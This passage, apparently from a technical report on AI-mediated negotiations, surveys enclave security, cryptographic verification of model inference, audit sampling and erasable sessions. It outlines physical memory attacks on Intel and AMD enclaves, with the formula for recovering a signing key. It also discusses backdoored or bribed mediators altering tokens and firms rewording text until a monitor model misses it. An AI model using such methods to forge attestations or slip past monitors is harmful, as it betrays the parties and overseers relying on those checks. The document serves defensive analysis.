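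Researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University used **WireTap**, a passive eavesdropping attack, to steal the key that an Intel SGX server uses to sign its attestations. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that the equipment costs under $1,000 and is all available second-hand. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that extracting the key took no more than 45 minutes.

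**Battering RAM** uses a device that interferes with memory traffic. KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop the attack, says the device costs under 50 euros. It behaves normally while the server starts, then redirects protected addresses to places the attacker controls, letting them corrupt encrypted data or replay old data. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attack affects Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP on machines with DDR4 memory, the older of the two types now common in servers. BadRAM, an earlier attack from the same team, needed only $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek. Intel and AMD fixed BadRAM in software, but the fixes do not stop Battering RAM.

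**TEE.fail** extends WireTap to the newer DDR5 memory. Chuang and colleagues say hobbyists could build their equipment for under $1,000, whereas earlier work had estimated the cost at about $170,000. They stole attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines and signing keys from a virtual machine protected by AMD's latest version of SEV-SNP.

The theft of an Intel key relies on a property of the signature scheme. Each signature uses the long-term private key *d* and a fresh secret number *k*, and satisfies

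*s* = (*z* + *rd*)/*k*,

where *r* and *s* are the signature, *z* is a hash of the message, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime. Anyone who learns *k* can solve for the private key:

*d* = (*sk* − *z*)/*r*.

The signing program processes *k* a few digits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table in memory for each group. By matching the scrambled data, the attacker can tell which entry the program fetched and so read off the digits of *k*. The attack needed only one signature, and constant-time code did not prevent it, because such code keeps the program's steps the same while the data still vary with *k*.

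In response to the first two attacks, Intel said that its memory encryption was never meant to stop someone with physical access, and that it did not plan to list the attacks in the public catalogue of security flaws. It added that an integrity mode on its newer server chips gives extra protection against the redirection in Battering RAM. Intel kept the same position in its *TEE.fail* (2025), which lists the 4th and 5th generations of its Xeon server chips and the Xeon 6 as the platforms covered by the new research. AMD plans no fix either, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and it gave the same answer about redirected memory in its *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. However, AMD sometimes does more than it has promised. In December 2025 it released extra protections for a different physical attack, which it describes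 in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*.

Both companies designed their server enclaves for data centres whose operators guard the machines. Chuang and colleagues point out that many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. Rivals who share a mediator are in that position. An up-to-date enclave is a serious obstacle to an administrator working remotely, but an administrator who can open the server needs only cheap equipment and some skill to get past it.

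### Why a stolen key is worse than a leaked session

Stealing the chip's attestation key does more damage than tapping the memory during one sale, which reveals one seller's minimum. With the key, a thief can run an altered mediator on an ordinary computer and sign a report that identifies it as the approved build running in a genuine enclave. Every check in the seller's policy then succeeds, so the thief can read both parties' limits and choose the price, in that sale and in every later one that accepts the key. The WireTap researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2025), said stolen keys allow "any hacker to masquerade as genuine SGX hardware".

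The chip maker can cancel the stolen attestation key's certificate, but only after somebody notices the theft, and a forged report looks exactly like a real one. Earlier sales are safer if the mediator created a new encryption key for each one and erased it afterwards, because the stolen key cannot then decrypt old messages.

Chuang and colleagues showed that such a thief could attack real services. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's ecosystem, uses Intel enclaves to keep customers' transactions secret from the machines' operators. With a forged attestation, an operator could trade ahead of its customers undetected, much as a mediator's operator could buy shares before a merger. Chuang and colleagues also passed off another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own, and ran AI software without protection while its users saw valid reports. On the Secret network, all the enclaves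 shared one master key, so breaking into a single machine exposed the whole network's data. For the same reason, a mediator should never share keys between sales.

### Making enclaves harder to cheat

The parties could run the mediator on chips from two makers and accept a price only if both enclaves produce it. If an attacker has an independent 10 percent chance of breaking each, it can rig the price with a probability of only 1 percent, but the chance that at least one enclave leaks both limits is

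1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

In practice the chances aren't independent, since TEE.fail works against both Intel and AMD with the same equipment. It is better to run each party's copy of the model on that party's own premises. Then only the short program that compares the two forms needs a neutral enclave, and it needs no GPU.

Another remedy is to verify where the machine is. Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, some services began to check that an enclave is in a secure data centre, or to accept only particular chips known to be in safe places. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes data-centre assurance for confidential virtual machines. Intel says that the owners of its servers can use the machines' certificates to show which ones they control. With a list of approved machines, a key stolen from a chip that is not on the list is useless, so a thief has to reach one that is. The parties still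 have to trust whoever runs the data centre. For a large sale, they could pick a site that neither side owns, register the chip's key on the day of installation, and have guards from both sides watch the server until the sale is over.

Tamper detection would help if the guards failed. Banks keep payment keys in modules that erase the keys when someone opens the case. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that calls for protecting enclaves against physical attacks if they hold the weights of dangerous AI models. An ordinary AI server is hard to seal because it needs cooling, cables and repairs, which is another reason to put only a small program in the neutral enclave. *SecDDR* (2022) proposes protecting the connection to memory with secret keys that the manufacturer builds into each memory module. The parties would then have to trust the memory maker as well as the processor maker.

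### The chip maker and its government

All these remedies assume that the chip maker is honest. When a party checks an AMD report, it follows a chain of certificates back to AMD's root key. Whoever controls that key can certify a signing key that belongs to no chip and give that signing key to the operator. AMD published part of its security processor's firmware in 2023, but Shen and Qin still describe the processor and the hardware beneath it as proprietary black boxes.

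This dependence is tolerable for most sales of companies, but a treaty could give the maker's government a motive to use the key. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and the US government took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025. The other side in a treaty negotiation could not rule out a secret order for one false certificate, which would require no change to any chip.

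The parties can make such an order harder to use by buying several servers from ordinary shops, choosing one at random, and accepting only reports signed with the key in that server's chip. A false certificate for any other key would then be useless. But this fails if the maker kept a copy of every chip's secrets or built the same hidden weakness into all of them.

Two governments could each insist on a chip from their own country and accept only results on which both chips agree, so that neither could rig the outcome alone. But each would have to enter its fallback position into a chip built by the other side's industry, and a manufacturer that had built weaknesses into the chip's enclave could use them to read that position.

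## Proofs of correct computation without trusted hardware

Parties who do not trust anyone's chips can try to rely on cryptography instead. Secure multi-party computation hides each party's input from everyone else. Homomorphic encryption lets an operator compute on data it cannot read. Zero-knowledge proofs of inference (running a trained model) show that a particular model produced a particular output. All three can easily handle a calculation as simple as a midpoint price. Language models are much harder because they do billions of multiplications for every token (a word or piece of a word) they read or write.

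### Computing on shares

Suppose the buyer is a group of three firms, which would contribute $30 million, $45 million and $20 million. They want to know their joint limit, but no firm wants to show the others what it would pay. Each firm splits its figure (in millions) into three shares. It picks two at random from 0 to 99 and chooses the third so that the last two digits of their sum give the secret. It keeps one share and sends one to each of the other firms:

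| | Held by A | Held by B | Held by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's figure, 30 | 12 | 71 | 47 |
| B's figure, 45 | 58 | 26 | 61 |
| C's figure, 20 | 33 | 14 | 73 |
| Last two digits of the total | 03 | 11 | 81 |

Each firm announces the last line of its own column. Since 3 + 11 + 81 = 95, the group's limit is $95 million. Firm A has seen one share of B's figure and one of C's, and both would look equally random whatever B and C had pledged. A can subtract its own 30 from 95 to learn that the other two pledged 65 between them, but the ideal mediator's answer would reveal that too.

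Multiplication takes more work. If the firms hold shares of two secret numbers *a* and *b*, the product is

(*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃)(*b*₁ + *b*₂ + *b*₃),

and terms such as *a*₁*b*₂ combine numbers that different firms hold. The firms have to exchange more messages, disguised with fresh random numbers, to calculate them. Comparing two hidden numbers takes many such steps.

A simple market needs few comparisons, and Danish farmers used one run this way in January 2008 to trade their contracts to grow sugar beet for Danisco, the country's only sugar processor. *Secure Multiparty Computation Goes Live* (Bogetoft et al., 2009) describes how it worked. The farmers' bids would have revealed how profitable their farms were, which Danisco could have used in later negotiations. About 1,200 farmers therefore sent encrypted shares of their bids to three servers, run by Danisco, the growers' association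 and the researchers. The servers added up supply and demand at each price and searched for the price at which the two were equal. The computation took about half an hour, and rights to grow some 25,000 tonnes of beet changed hands. The farmers had to trust that all three servers would follow the protocol and that no two would pool their shares.

This method is far too slow for a model that reads contracts. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), most tests stop at models the size of BERT, an early language model with a few hundred million weights. The largest models it lists have 7 billion weights. PUMA, a system from 2023, took about five minutes per token to run one of these on three servers that were assumed to follow the protocol. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) measured about 25 tokens per second from ordinary server software running a 32-billion-weight model. Ignoring differences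 in hardware, PUMA is about 7,500 times slower, with a model less than a quarter of the size. It would need almost two days to write a 500-token proposal.

Newer systems are more efficient but make similar assumptions. *FuseFSS* (2026) splits the work between two servers and reports results for BERT-large on inputs of 128 tokens. It assumes that both servers follow the protocol, and it does not hide the shape of the computation, such as its dimensions.

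If each party runs its own copy of the model on its own premises, the joint computation only needs to compare two short forms, which takes far fewer operations than running a language model. Multi-party computation could replace the neutral enclave for that step, so neither side would have to rely on a chip made by the other side's industry. Rivals should choose a protocol that withstands parties who break the rules, although it takes more computation than the version the Danish servers used. With two parties, one may still be able to learn the result and quit before the other learns it.

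Shumailov and colleagues suggest dividing the work in a related way. A model would handle the parts of a task that are too unwieldy for cryptography and write the rest as a circuit, a fixed sequence of simple operations, which the parties could run under multi-party computation. In a company sale, the parties could read the circuit before running it.

### Computing on encrypted data

Homomorphic encryption leaves the computing to one operator. A toy scheme for single digits shows how an operator can calculate with numbers it cannot read. The owner of the data keeps a secret key, here 1,001. To encrypt a digit, the owner adds a random multiple of 10 (the noise) and a random multiple of 1,001:

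3 becomes 3 + 20 + 7 × 1,001 = 7,030

2 becomes 2 + 10 + 4 × 1,001 = 4,016

To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 1,001 and keeps the last digit of the remainder. The operator doesn't know this key but can add the two encrypted numbers to get 11,046. Dividing that by 1,001 leaves a remainder of 35, so the owner reads 5, which is 3 + 2. If the operator multiplies the encrypted numbers instead, it gets 28,232,480. The remainder is then 276, so the owner reads 6, which is 3 × 2.

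A second multiplication by 4,016 gives the wrong answer. The noisy value should now be 276 × 12 = 3,312, but that is larger than the key, so the owner gets a remainder of 309 and reads the last digit as 9 instead of 2. Every multiplication increases the noise, and a language model needs long chains of multiplications.

*TurboFHE* (2026) describes CKKS, the scheme that most encrypted language models use. CKKS packs thousands of numbers into each encrypted object, but its arithmetic is only approximate. An encrypted number can go through only a limited number of multiplications in a row before a step called bootstrapping has to restore its capacity for more. In *MOAI* (2026), an encrypted run of Llama-3-8B, which has 8 billion weights, on one token took a little over a second of graphics-processor time for each bootstrapping step and 12.22 seconds per layer for one pair of large matrix multiplications.

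*An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best complete timing. The system took 366.4 seconds to pass a 128-token input, roughly a hundred words, through all 32 layers of Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100. An earlier design took 1,651.9 seconds on the same hardware. Each pass predicts one further token, so writing a reply takes many passes. The paper gives no slowdown relative to ordinary inference, but Solberg timed ordinary software reading 4,096 tokens with a 32-billion-weight model in 0.46 seconds. That is about 25,000 times as fast per token read, with a model four times as large, although the graphics processors and input lengths differ.

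CKKS can only add and multiply, so designers replace the model's other functions with polynomials that are accurate only within a certain range. Fan and colleagues set those ranges using ordinary text and add safety margins, because they can't guarantee that every input will stay inside them. A party to a negotiation might look for text that pushes an input outside its range.

Fan and colleagues also assume that the operator may try to learn private information but follows the procedure. Homomorphic encryption by itself protects only confidentiality, because it allows encrypted numbers to be changed without decrypting them, as when the buyer turned an encrypted 80 into an 81. A bribed operator could add 5.5 to an encrypted price of $87.5 million and raise the proposal to $93 million.

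The parties must also decide who holds the key. Fan and colleagues describe a setup with one client, who encrypts the input and decrypts the answer. In a mediation, a buyer who held the only key could also decrypt the seller's papers. The parties would have to split the key so that they could decrypt only the agreed output, and only together.

### Proving which model ran

Checking a calculation can be much cheaper than repeating it. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Suppose a server claims that the product of *A* and *B* is *C*. The checker picks a random list of numbers *r* and tests whether

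*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

For 5,000 × 5,000 matrices, the standard way of multiplying *A* by *B* takes 125 billion multiplications, while the test takes 75 million. A wrong *C* passes only if its errors cancel out for that *r*, which is very unlikely if the server could not predict *r*.

Proofs of inference extend this kind of test to the whole run. The server commits to the weights and the intermediate numbers. Random challenges then reduce the claims about each layer to claims about a few combined values, and the server opens its commitments only at those points. The server gets the challenges by hashing everything it has committed to so far, so it cannot choose convenient ones, and anyone can check the proof later without repeating the run. Solberg calculates that a false proof has about a 1 in 10³¹ chance of passing Sable's checks, counting some extra computing work that the design forces on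 a cheating server. A zero-knowledge version also masks the opened values so that they reveal nothing about the weights.

These proofs became practical for large models in 2026. Three years earlier, Sun and colleagues could point only to proofs for models about the size of GPT-2, which has at most 1.5 billion weights. *DiFR* (2025) cites a later system that took about 2,646 seconds per token with a 7-billion-weight model. Then, in November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, and Solberg published Sable the same month. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Solberg's paper give these figures, which come from the developers' own tests:

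| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-32B | Llama 4 Maverick |
| Weights | 32 billion, all used for each token | 400 billion, about 17 billion used for each token |
| Proving time on one GPU | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens (Qwen2.5-32B) | about 9 s per 1,024 tokens, averaged over a batch |
| Slowdown against ordinary inference | about 90 times | 72 to 94 times |
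| Longest text proved | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Size of one proof | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens | 19 MB |
| Time to check it | 19 s | 17 s |
| Hides the weights | no | yes |

According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system called VerInf needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same Llama model.

Proofs are now affordable for a large sale. At public rental prices, Solberg's proof costs 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens and 28 cents for 16,384 tokens. Length is a bigger problem. A merger agreement with its schedules can be far longer than 16,384 tokens, or roughly 12,000 words, and Solberg's graphics processor ran out of memory when he tried 32,000 tokens.

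The parties must also check what a proof covers. Ticong notes in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that FlashProve's main benchmark checked only one generated token per request, although Anthropic also tested checking every token of a reply and found no measurable difference in speed. Solberg points out that FlashProve doesn't detect whether someone has cut a reply short. A mediator's operator could use that gap to drop the last clause of a proposal, such as "provided the buyer takes on the pension debt". A Sable proof covers every token, the stopping rule, and any random choices, which must follow from a seed that the client helped set.

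Anthropic and its collaborators used Lean to prove FlashProve's security properties, but Help Net Security reports that they don't guarantee the paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. According to Infobae, Anthropic also warns that the time it takes to generate a proof might leak information about the weights.

Secrecy is a bigger problem for a mediator than for a chatbot. Infobae explains that anyone with the model's published fingerprint, the question and the reply can check a FlashProve proof. But if one central model reads both sides' papers, the question includes the seller's papers, which the buyer must not see. Sable has a further problem because its proofs aren't zero-knowledge and reveal some of the model's intermediate values to the checker. In both systems, the machine that generates the proof has to read everything. A proof of inference therefore verifies the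 computation, but the parties still need an enclave or something similar to keep the operator from reading their negotiating limits.

Song (2026) claims in *FlashProve-Next* to hide prompts as well as weights, and to prove ordinary inference without changing how the server works. That would suit a central mediator much better. But Song is an independent researcher and lists part of the zero-knowledge argument as unfinished. One proof for a model with 600 million weights also took 450 seconds.

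When each party has its own copy of the model, it knows its own papers and can check a proof about its own form. It has little need for one about the other side's form, because the other side could misreport its figures even if it runs the model correctly. The parties therefore need proofs of inference most when a central model reads everything, which is also when current proofs are hardest to use.

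### Running the model again

A check that takes less computation is to rerun the committed model with the same input and random seed and compare the outputs. On ordinary servers, an honest operator may fail this check because computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If the machine adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

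A graphics processor splits long sums into pieces, and how it splits them can depend on how many customers' requests it is processing together. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that a provider may also send two identical requests to different hardware. The resulting numerical differences are tiny, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. *LLM-42* (2026) finds that this seldom happens at any given token. Once it does, the rest of the text can diverge, because the model builds on what it has already written.

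Engineers can prevent this by fixing the order of every sum, but this limits how much the graphics processor can do in parallel. LLM-42 instead generates text in the usual way, checks it with a deterministic run, and rolls back when the outputs differ. *CoRun* (2026) pads requests to standard sizes. In its tests on three models, 32 prompts gave identical results whether the server processed them alone or together, though each reply had at most 8 tokens. *Vosti* (2026) offers a formal proof that its engine's output for each request depends only on the model's configuration and that request's own history.

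The slowdown depends on how many requests the server handles at once. Solberg's engine uses only whole numbers, so rounding and the order of sums cannot change its answers. It wrote text slightly faster than ordinary 8-bit software when handling one request, but at 79 percent of that software's speed when handling 32. It also took 2.7 times as long as the ordinary software to read 32 long prompts. A mediator for a large sale doesn't have to share its server, so it could run each request alone on a fixed type of machine and avoid most of the variation with almost no loss of speed.

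Other researchers accept small numerical differences and look for large ones. In *TOPLOC* (Ong, Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), the server saves a fingerprint of the model's internal values, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A checker with the same model recomputes those values and tests whether they are close enough. DiFR compares the server's tokens with those from a trusted copy of the model using the same random seed. It can detect within 300 tokens that a provider is storing the weights at only 4 bits each to save money. *IMMACULATE* (2026) audits a selection of requests and has the server prove that its calculation stayed within an allowed distance of the full-precision model.

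*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a method that checks only part of each run. The server commits to all its intermediate values, then reveals the ones along a path through the network. The commitment takes 5.8 milliseconds and the check takes about 12 milliseconds, whereas the older zkLLM system took 388.3 seconds to prove a run of a 7-billion-weight model.

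These checks suit a customer who suspects a provider of substituting a cheaper model, which would slightly change almost every token, but a bribed operator might change only one token. Suppose the mediator's model assigns almost the same probability to "$87 million" and "$88 million". An operator who picks the higher figure moves $1 million to the seller, and a test that accepts either of two tokens with similar probabilities may miss this. The parties should insist on an exact match for the price, or have ordinary code calculate it.

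Anyone who re-runs the model to check its output must see the documents it read. A party can re-run its own copy, but to check a central model, the two sides would have to appoint someone they both trust with their secrets.

### Checking one session in twenty

An operator with many customers may find it too expensive to re-run everything. Suppose auditors re-run 5 percent of sessions, and a re-run always exposes tampering. They choose the sessions at random, after the operator has committed to the results, so the operator can't behave well only when someone is watching. A single rigged session escapes 95 percent of the time. The chance that *n* rigged sessions all escape is

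0.95ⁿ,

which is 49 percent for 14 sessions, 10 percent for 45 and 1 percent for 90. An operator who kept cheating would almost certainly be found out in the end, but it would get away with 19 rigged sessions on average first.

Whether this deters the operator depends on the penalty. If rigging one sale pays $7 million and a caught cheat keeps nothing from that sale, cheating is unprofitable on average when

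0.05 × penalty > 0.95 × $7 million,

so the penalty must exceed $133 million. A large company that would lose its whole mediation business might face a loss of that size. A small firm, or an administrator who plans to disappear, would not.

A check that a cheater has a 95 percent chance of escaping does not protect a single treaty. Sun and colleagues observe that systems which detect and punish cheating afterwards work poorly when a rare success brings a very large gain. It is sensible to re-run the whole session before anybody signs, since this takes only one more run. However, the re-run will not reveal whether the operator has copied a government's fallback position, because the results will still match.

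### Correct runs with bad results

None of these methods shows that the model judged well, so the parties must test its judgement separately, using the exact version they will rely on. Solberg's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B picked the same next token as the original at only 86.3 percent of positions in a standard text. Ticong reports in FlashProve's documentation that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference matched the whole-number model's first choice at every position. The results of testing the original model for neutrality might therefore not carry over to the provable version.

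These methods also do not show that anyone told the model the truth. Suppose the seller's accounts leave out a $4 million debt that will pass to the buyer. Unaware of the debt, the buyer reports a limit of $95 million instead of $91 million. Every commitment opens properly and every proof is valid, but the mediator proposes $87.5 million instead of $85.5 million, and the buyer overpays by $2 million.

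## Deleting secrets after failed talks while keeping evidence for an audit

A seller could prevent surprises like the hidden debt by letting the buyer inspect everything before it bids. But the most interested buyer is often a competitor, whose engineers could study the seller's unpatented manufacturing process and remember it after the buyer walks away without paying. If the parties send AI delegates instead, an AI mediator could let them read everything and then erase the session if the talks fail, but this would also erase the evidence of any cheating.

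### Why inventors keep quiet

In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, but no longer needs to pay once they have seen it. Patents help only if the inventor is willing to publish the invention, and a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) only if the inventor can discover the misuse, prove it and afford a lawsuit.

Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, model this as a game. An idea is worth *ω* with an investor's backing, but only *α*₀*ω* if the inventor develops it alone, where *α*₀ is a fraction. The inventor shows the investor a part of the idea worth *ω̂*. The investor can then pay a price *P* or simply take what it has seen:

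| | Inventor gets | Investor gets |
|---|---|---|
| **Investor pays** | *P* + *α*₀(*ω* − *ω̂*) | *ω̂* − *P* |
| **Investor takes the idea** | *α*₀(*ω* − *ω̂*) | *ω̂* |

The investor does better by taking the idea than by paying any positive price for it. The inventor foresees this, so she doesn't disclose the idea and keeps *α*₀*ω*, its value without backing. If the idea is worth $10 million with backing and $4 million without, the two sides together miss out on a $6 million gain.

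Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send AI delegates into a secure enclave. The inventor's delegate shows the idea to the investor's delegate, and the two bargain. If they agree, the program releases the idea and the payment together. Otherwise it erases the session, and the investor learns only that there is no deal. The model assumes that the delegates split the gain equally, which gives the inventor a share of the idea's value equal to

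*θ* = (1 + *α*₀)/2.

In the example, *θ* is 0.7, so the price is $7 million and each side gains $3 million compared with no deal.

The paper's main theorem assumes that the delegates serve their principals faithfully and that the idea is worth no more than the enclave can protect. Under these assumptions, the only equilibrium is for the inventor to reveal the whole idea and the investor to pay *θω*. If the idea is worth more than the enclave can protect, the inventor reveals only a part worth as much as the enclave can protect, which is better than revealing nothing.

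Delegates also make mistakes, so the investor caps its delegate's budget, and the inventor's delegate refuses offers that are too low. In one example, the best possible idea is worth 1 and the inventor's share is 60 percent. Without the cap, the investor profits on average as long as payment errors stay below 0.4, and the cap raises that limit to 0.6.

The inventor could instead keep the idea secret and prove facts about it with zero-knowledge proofs. Stephenson and colleagues object that the buyer has to know which facts to ask about. For example, a buyer who wants a forklift might accept proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and then receive an elephant. A proof can also reveal too much. During the Second World War, confirmation that a nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes even without any details.

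### How an enclave forgets

The parties check beforehand that the approved program contains the right deletion steps, because nobody can inspect an enclave afterwards and confirm that it has deleted something. When a session starts, the program creates a new encryption key, keeps it only in the enclave's memory, and uses it to encrypt everything it stores elsewhere. If the talks fail, the program overwrites the key and clears its working memory, including the memory of any graphics processor it used. The operator may still have encrypted files, but nobody can read them.

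A power cut has much the same effect, because it erases the key from memory. The program must never save the key to disk, or the operator could restore an old copy of the session and continue it.

Remote attestation shows that this program is running but does not cover copies outside the enclave, such as a summary on an adviser's laptop.

### How valuable a secret can be

Because enclaves can fail, Stephenson and colleagues suggest splitting the secret among enclaves from different providers, so that it takes *k* of them to reconstruct it. Suppose *k* providers conspire to steal a secret worth *ω* and divide the proceeds equally. Each provider's breach has an independent probability *p* of being detected. If any breach is detected, every conspirator incurs a penalty *C* and gains nothing.

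The chance that the whole conspiracy stays hidden is (1 − *p*)^*k*. The theft therefore doesn't pay when

(1 − *p*)^*k* · *ω*/*k* ≤ (1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) · *C*,

which rearranges to

*ω* ≤ *kC*(1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*) / (1 − *p*)^*k*.

(The paper's main text prints a different inequality before this result, but its appendix uses the one above.) With *p* = 5 percent and *C* = $10 million, the limits are:

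| Providers who must conspire | Chance of discovery | Largest safe secret |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | $0.5 million |
| 3 | 14% | $5 million |
| 10 | 40% | $67 million |

In the company sale, knowing the seller's minimum price is worth $7 million to the buyer. Requiring four conspirators to expose it would protect it, because that requirement protects secrets worth up to about $9 million.

If breaches leave no trace, *p* is zero and so is the limit, however large the penalty. This is a serious weakness because someone who passively taps a server's memory may leave no evidence. The formula also assumes that conspirators gain nothing if they are caught, but they would still know the secret. If they keep its full value after being caught, the limit for ten providers falls from $67 million to $40 million.

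Stephenson and colleagues estimate that a scheme requiring three of five cloud providers could protect about $1 billion. They assume that each provider would lose $7.5 billion if caught, and that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to notice. If discoveries are independent instead, their other figures give about $340 million. A rogue administrator has far less to lose than a cloud company. With a penalty of $10 million, the scheme would protect only $1.4 million, even under their more favourable assumption about discovery.

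The delegates also have to read the idea. If one enclave puts the pieces together for them, a thief needs to break only that enclave, so *k* is 1 during the talks. Secure multi-party computation would avoid this but is far too slow for a large model. The higher limits in the table therefore apply much more to a stored secret than to one under negotiation.

### When forgetting pays

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) covers forgetting more generally. It describes a hypothetical pill that erases chosen memories and lets other people see that you have taken it. An enclave could do the same for an AI agent.

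In one example, a shop offers the same product to the same customer on two days. The customer's value for it is the same each day and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A shop that remembers charges 0.3 on the first day. If the customer buys, the shop infers a high value and charges 0.6 on the second day. If not, it charges 0.3 again. Customers who value the product at between 0.3 and 0.6 therefore refuse to buy on the first day, to avoid the higher price. The shop's average income is

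0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

If a shop visibly forgets, it charges 0.5 each day and earns 0.5 on average. An operator that mediates for the same companies every year faces a similar problem. If it remembers a company's limits from the last negotiation, the company has a reason to hide its limits in the next one.

Forgetting can also be a bargaining tactic. Schlegel and Sun describe a carpet seller who asks for $10,000 and a buyer who offers $4,000. Each pretends they will never move, and normally each waits for the other to give in. But a buyer who visibly forgets how long the wait has lasted cannot be worn down, and in one equilibrium the seller accepts $4,000. Parties to a mediation should therefore agree on what both delegates will forget.

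In another example, a gang kills shopkeepers who offer too little protection money, so that later victims will pay more. If the gang can see that all the shopkeepers forget its past, it has no reputation to gain from violence and accepts small payments. But honest traders depend on reputation too. If the record of a seller's lies is erased after every failed sale, the next buyer gets no warning.

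### Whether delegates know when it is safe to talk

Erasing the session encourages disclosure only if the delegates act as though the erasure will happen. A language model cannot detect where it is running, so evidence about its surroundings has to reach it through its prompt. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how ten models respond to such evidence. Each model played an inventor's delegate replying to an investor's request for full technical details. The study ran each model five times on every combination of ten inventions and four conditions, for 2,000 runs in total.

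In one condition, the prompt warned the model that it was not in an enclave and that its messages might leak. In the other three, the prompt claimed that it was in an enclave that would erase failed talks. Two of those conditions also required the model to call a checking tool, which reported either a valid attestation or a failed one. Another model then scored how much of the invention the reply revealed, from 0 to 1:

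| Model | No enclave | Enclave claimed | Valid attestation | Failed attestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| All ten models | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models, by 40 to 99 percent compared with the bare claim. A valid attestation raised disclosure in seven models and lowered it in three, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which revealed about 71 percent less.

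The bare claim of safety raised average disclosure by almost half, so a dishonest operator could get many delegates to disclose more just by telling them they were safe. GPT-5.2 revealed 44 percent of the invention even after a failed check, although a rational inventor in Stephenson and colleagues' model would reveal nothing. At the other extreme, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed only a quarter when everything was in order. That may be less of a mistake than it looks, because the test scored a single reply and a careful negotiator might reveal an idea in stages. Bottazzi and Park also simulated the enclave and its attestations.

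The researchers had earlier tried the same kind of erasable talks in Diplomacy, a board game about alliances. They expected AI players to form more alliances, but the players formed fewer and weaker ones and exchanged fewer messages.

An attestation policy on the inventor's own computer prevents the most dangerous error, because the delegate never has to judge whether the enclave is genuine. It does not help with delegates that are reluctant to share information even in a safe enclave.

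### What an erased session could hide

Suppose the seller's delegate assures the buyer's delegate that the company has no pension debts. The parties sign, and the assurance turns out to be false. In the version of the scheme that Bottazzi and Park describe, the principals receive only the final agreement, so the buyer cannot prove what the seller's delegate said.

Erasure would also protect a developer who had planted a backdoor that shifts every price by 1 percent, because an auditor could find that bias only by comparing many sessions.

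Cartels may be the hardest case. Two cement makers could open merger talks they never intend to finish. Each tells the mediator its costs and planned prices, and the mediator recommends that both charge 6 percent more, then deletes the session. Ordinary cartels have trouble because members secretly undercut one another and investigators can use their messages as evidence. A confidential mediator helps with both problems. It can read each firm's invoices and tell the other only whether that firm kept to the agreed price, and it leaves no messages for investigators to find.

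Forethought lists collusion between AI companies against the rest of society among the dangers of coordination technology. It also describes a conflict between privacy and oversight in AI services that introduce people with compatible aims. If the data are widely available, governments and companies can use them for surveillance, but if they are completely private, criminals can use the service to find one another. Forethought does not claim to know the best answer.

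Competition authorities can sometimes act without messages as evidence. The European Commission adopted new guidelines on abuses by dominant companies on 3 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU Article 102 Guidelines What Businesses Need To Know Now*. Mondaq's *New EU Guidelines On Abusive Exclusionary Conduct* reports that the Commission expects algorithms to lead to more findings of "collective dominance", in which several firms coordinate without any explicit agreement. Investigators could start from the firms' behaviour in the market. But dominance alone is legal, and the guidelines concern conduct that shuts out competitors, so they would not help much against two cement makers that simply raised their prices.

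### Keeping evidence without keeping the papers

Some kinds of misconduct leave evidence that the parties can keep safely. To guard against fraud, the delegates can list every factual statement the buyer is relying on, and the program can copy the list into the contract if there is a deal. Company sales already do this through warranties. If the talks fail, the buyer has paid nothing for the company, so it needs the record much less.

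To detect a bias towards whichever side comes first, the mediator can run each sale in both orders and add the price difference to a running total before it erases the session. Auditors see only the total after, say, 100 sales, so they don't learn any party's limits. The total would probably not reveal a backdoor that someone uses only once.

Evidence of a cartel is in what the firms discussed, so auditors need a transcript and not just a total. A second model in the enclave could stop any conversation about customers' prices, but the firms could test wording on a copy of that model until they found some it missed. The case for keeping a full record is therefore strongest when the parties are competitors.

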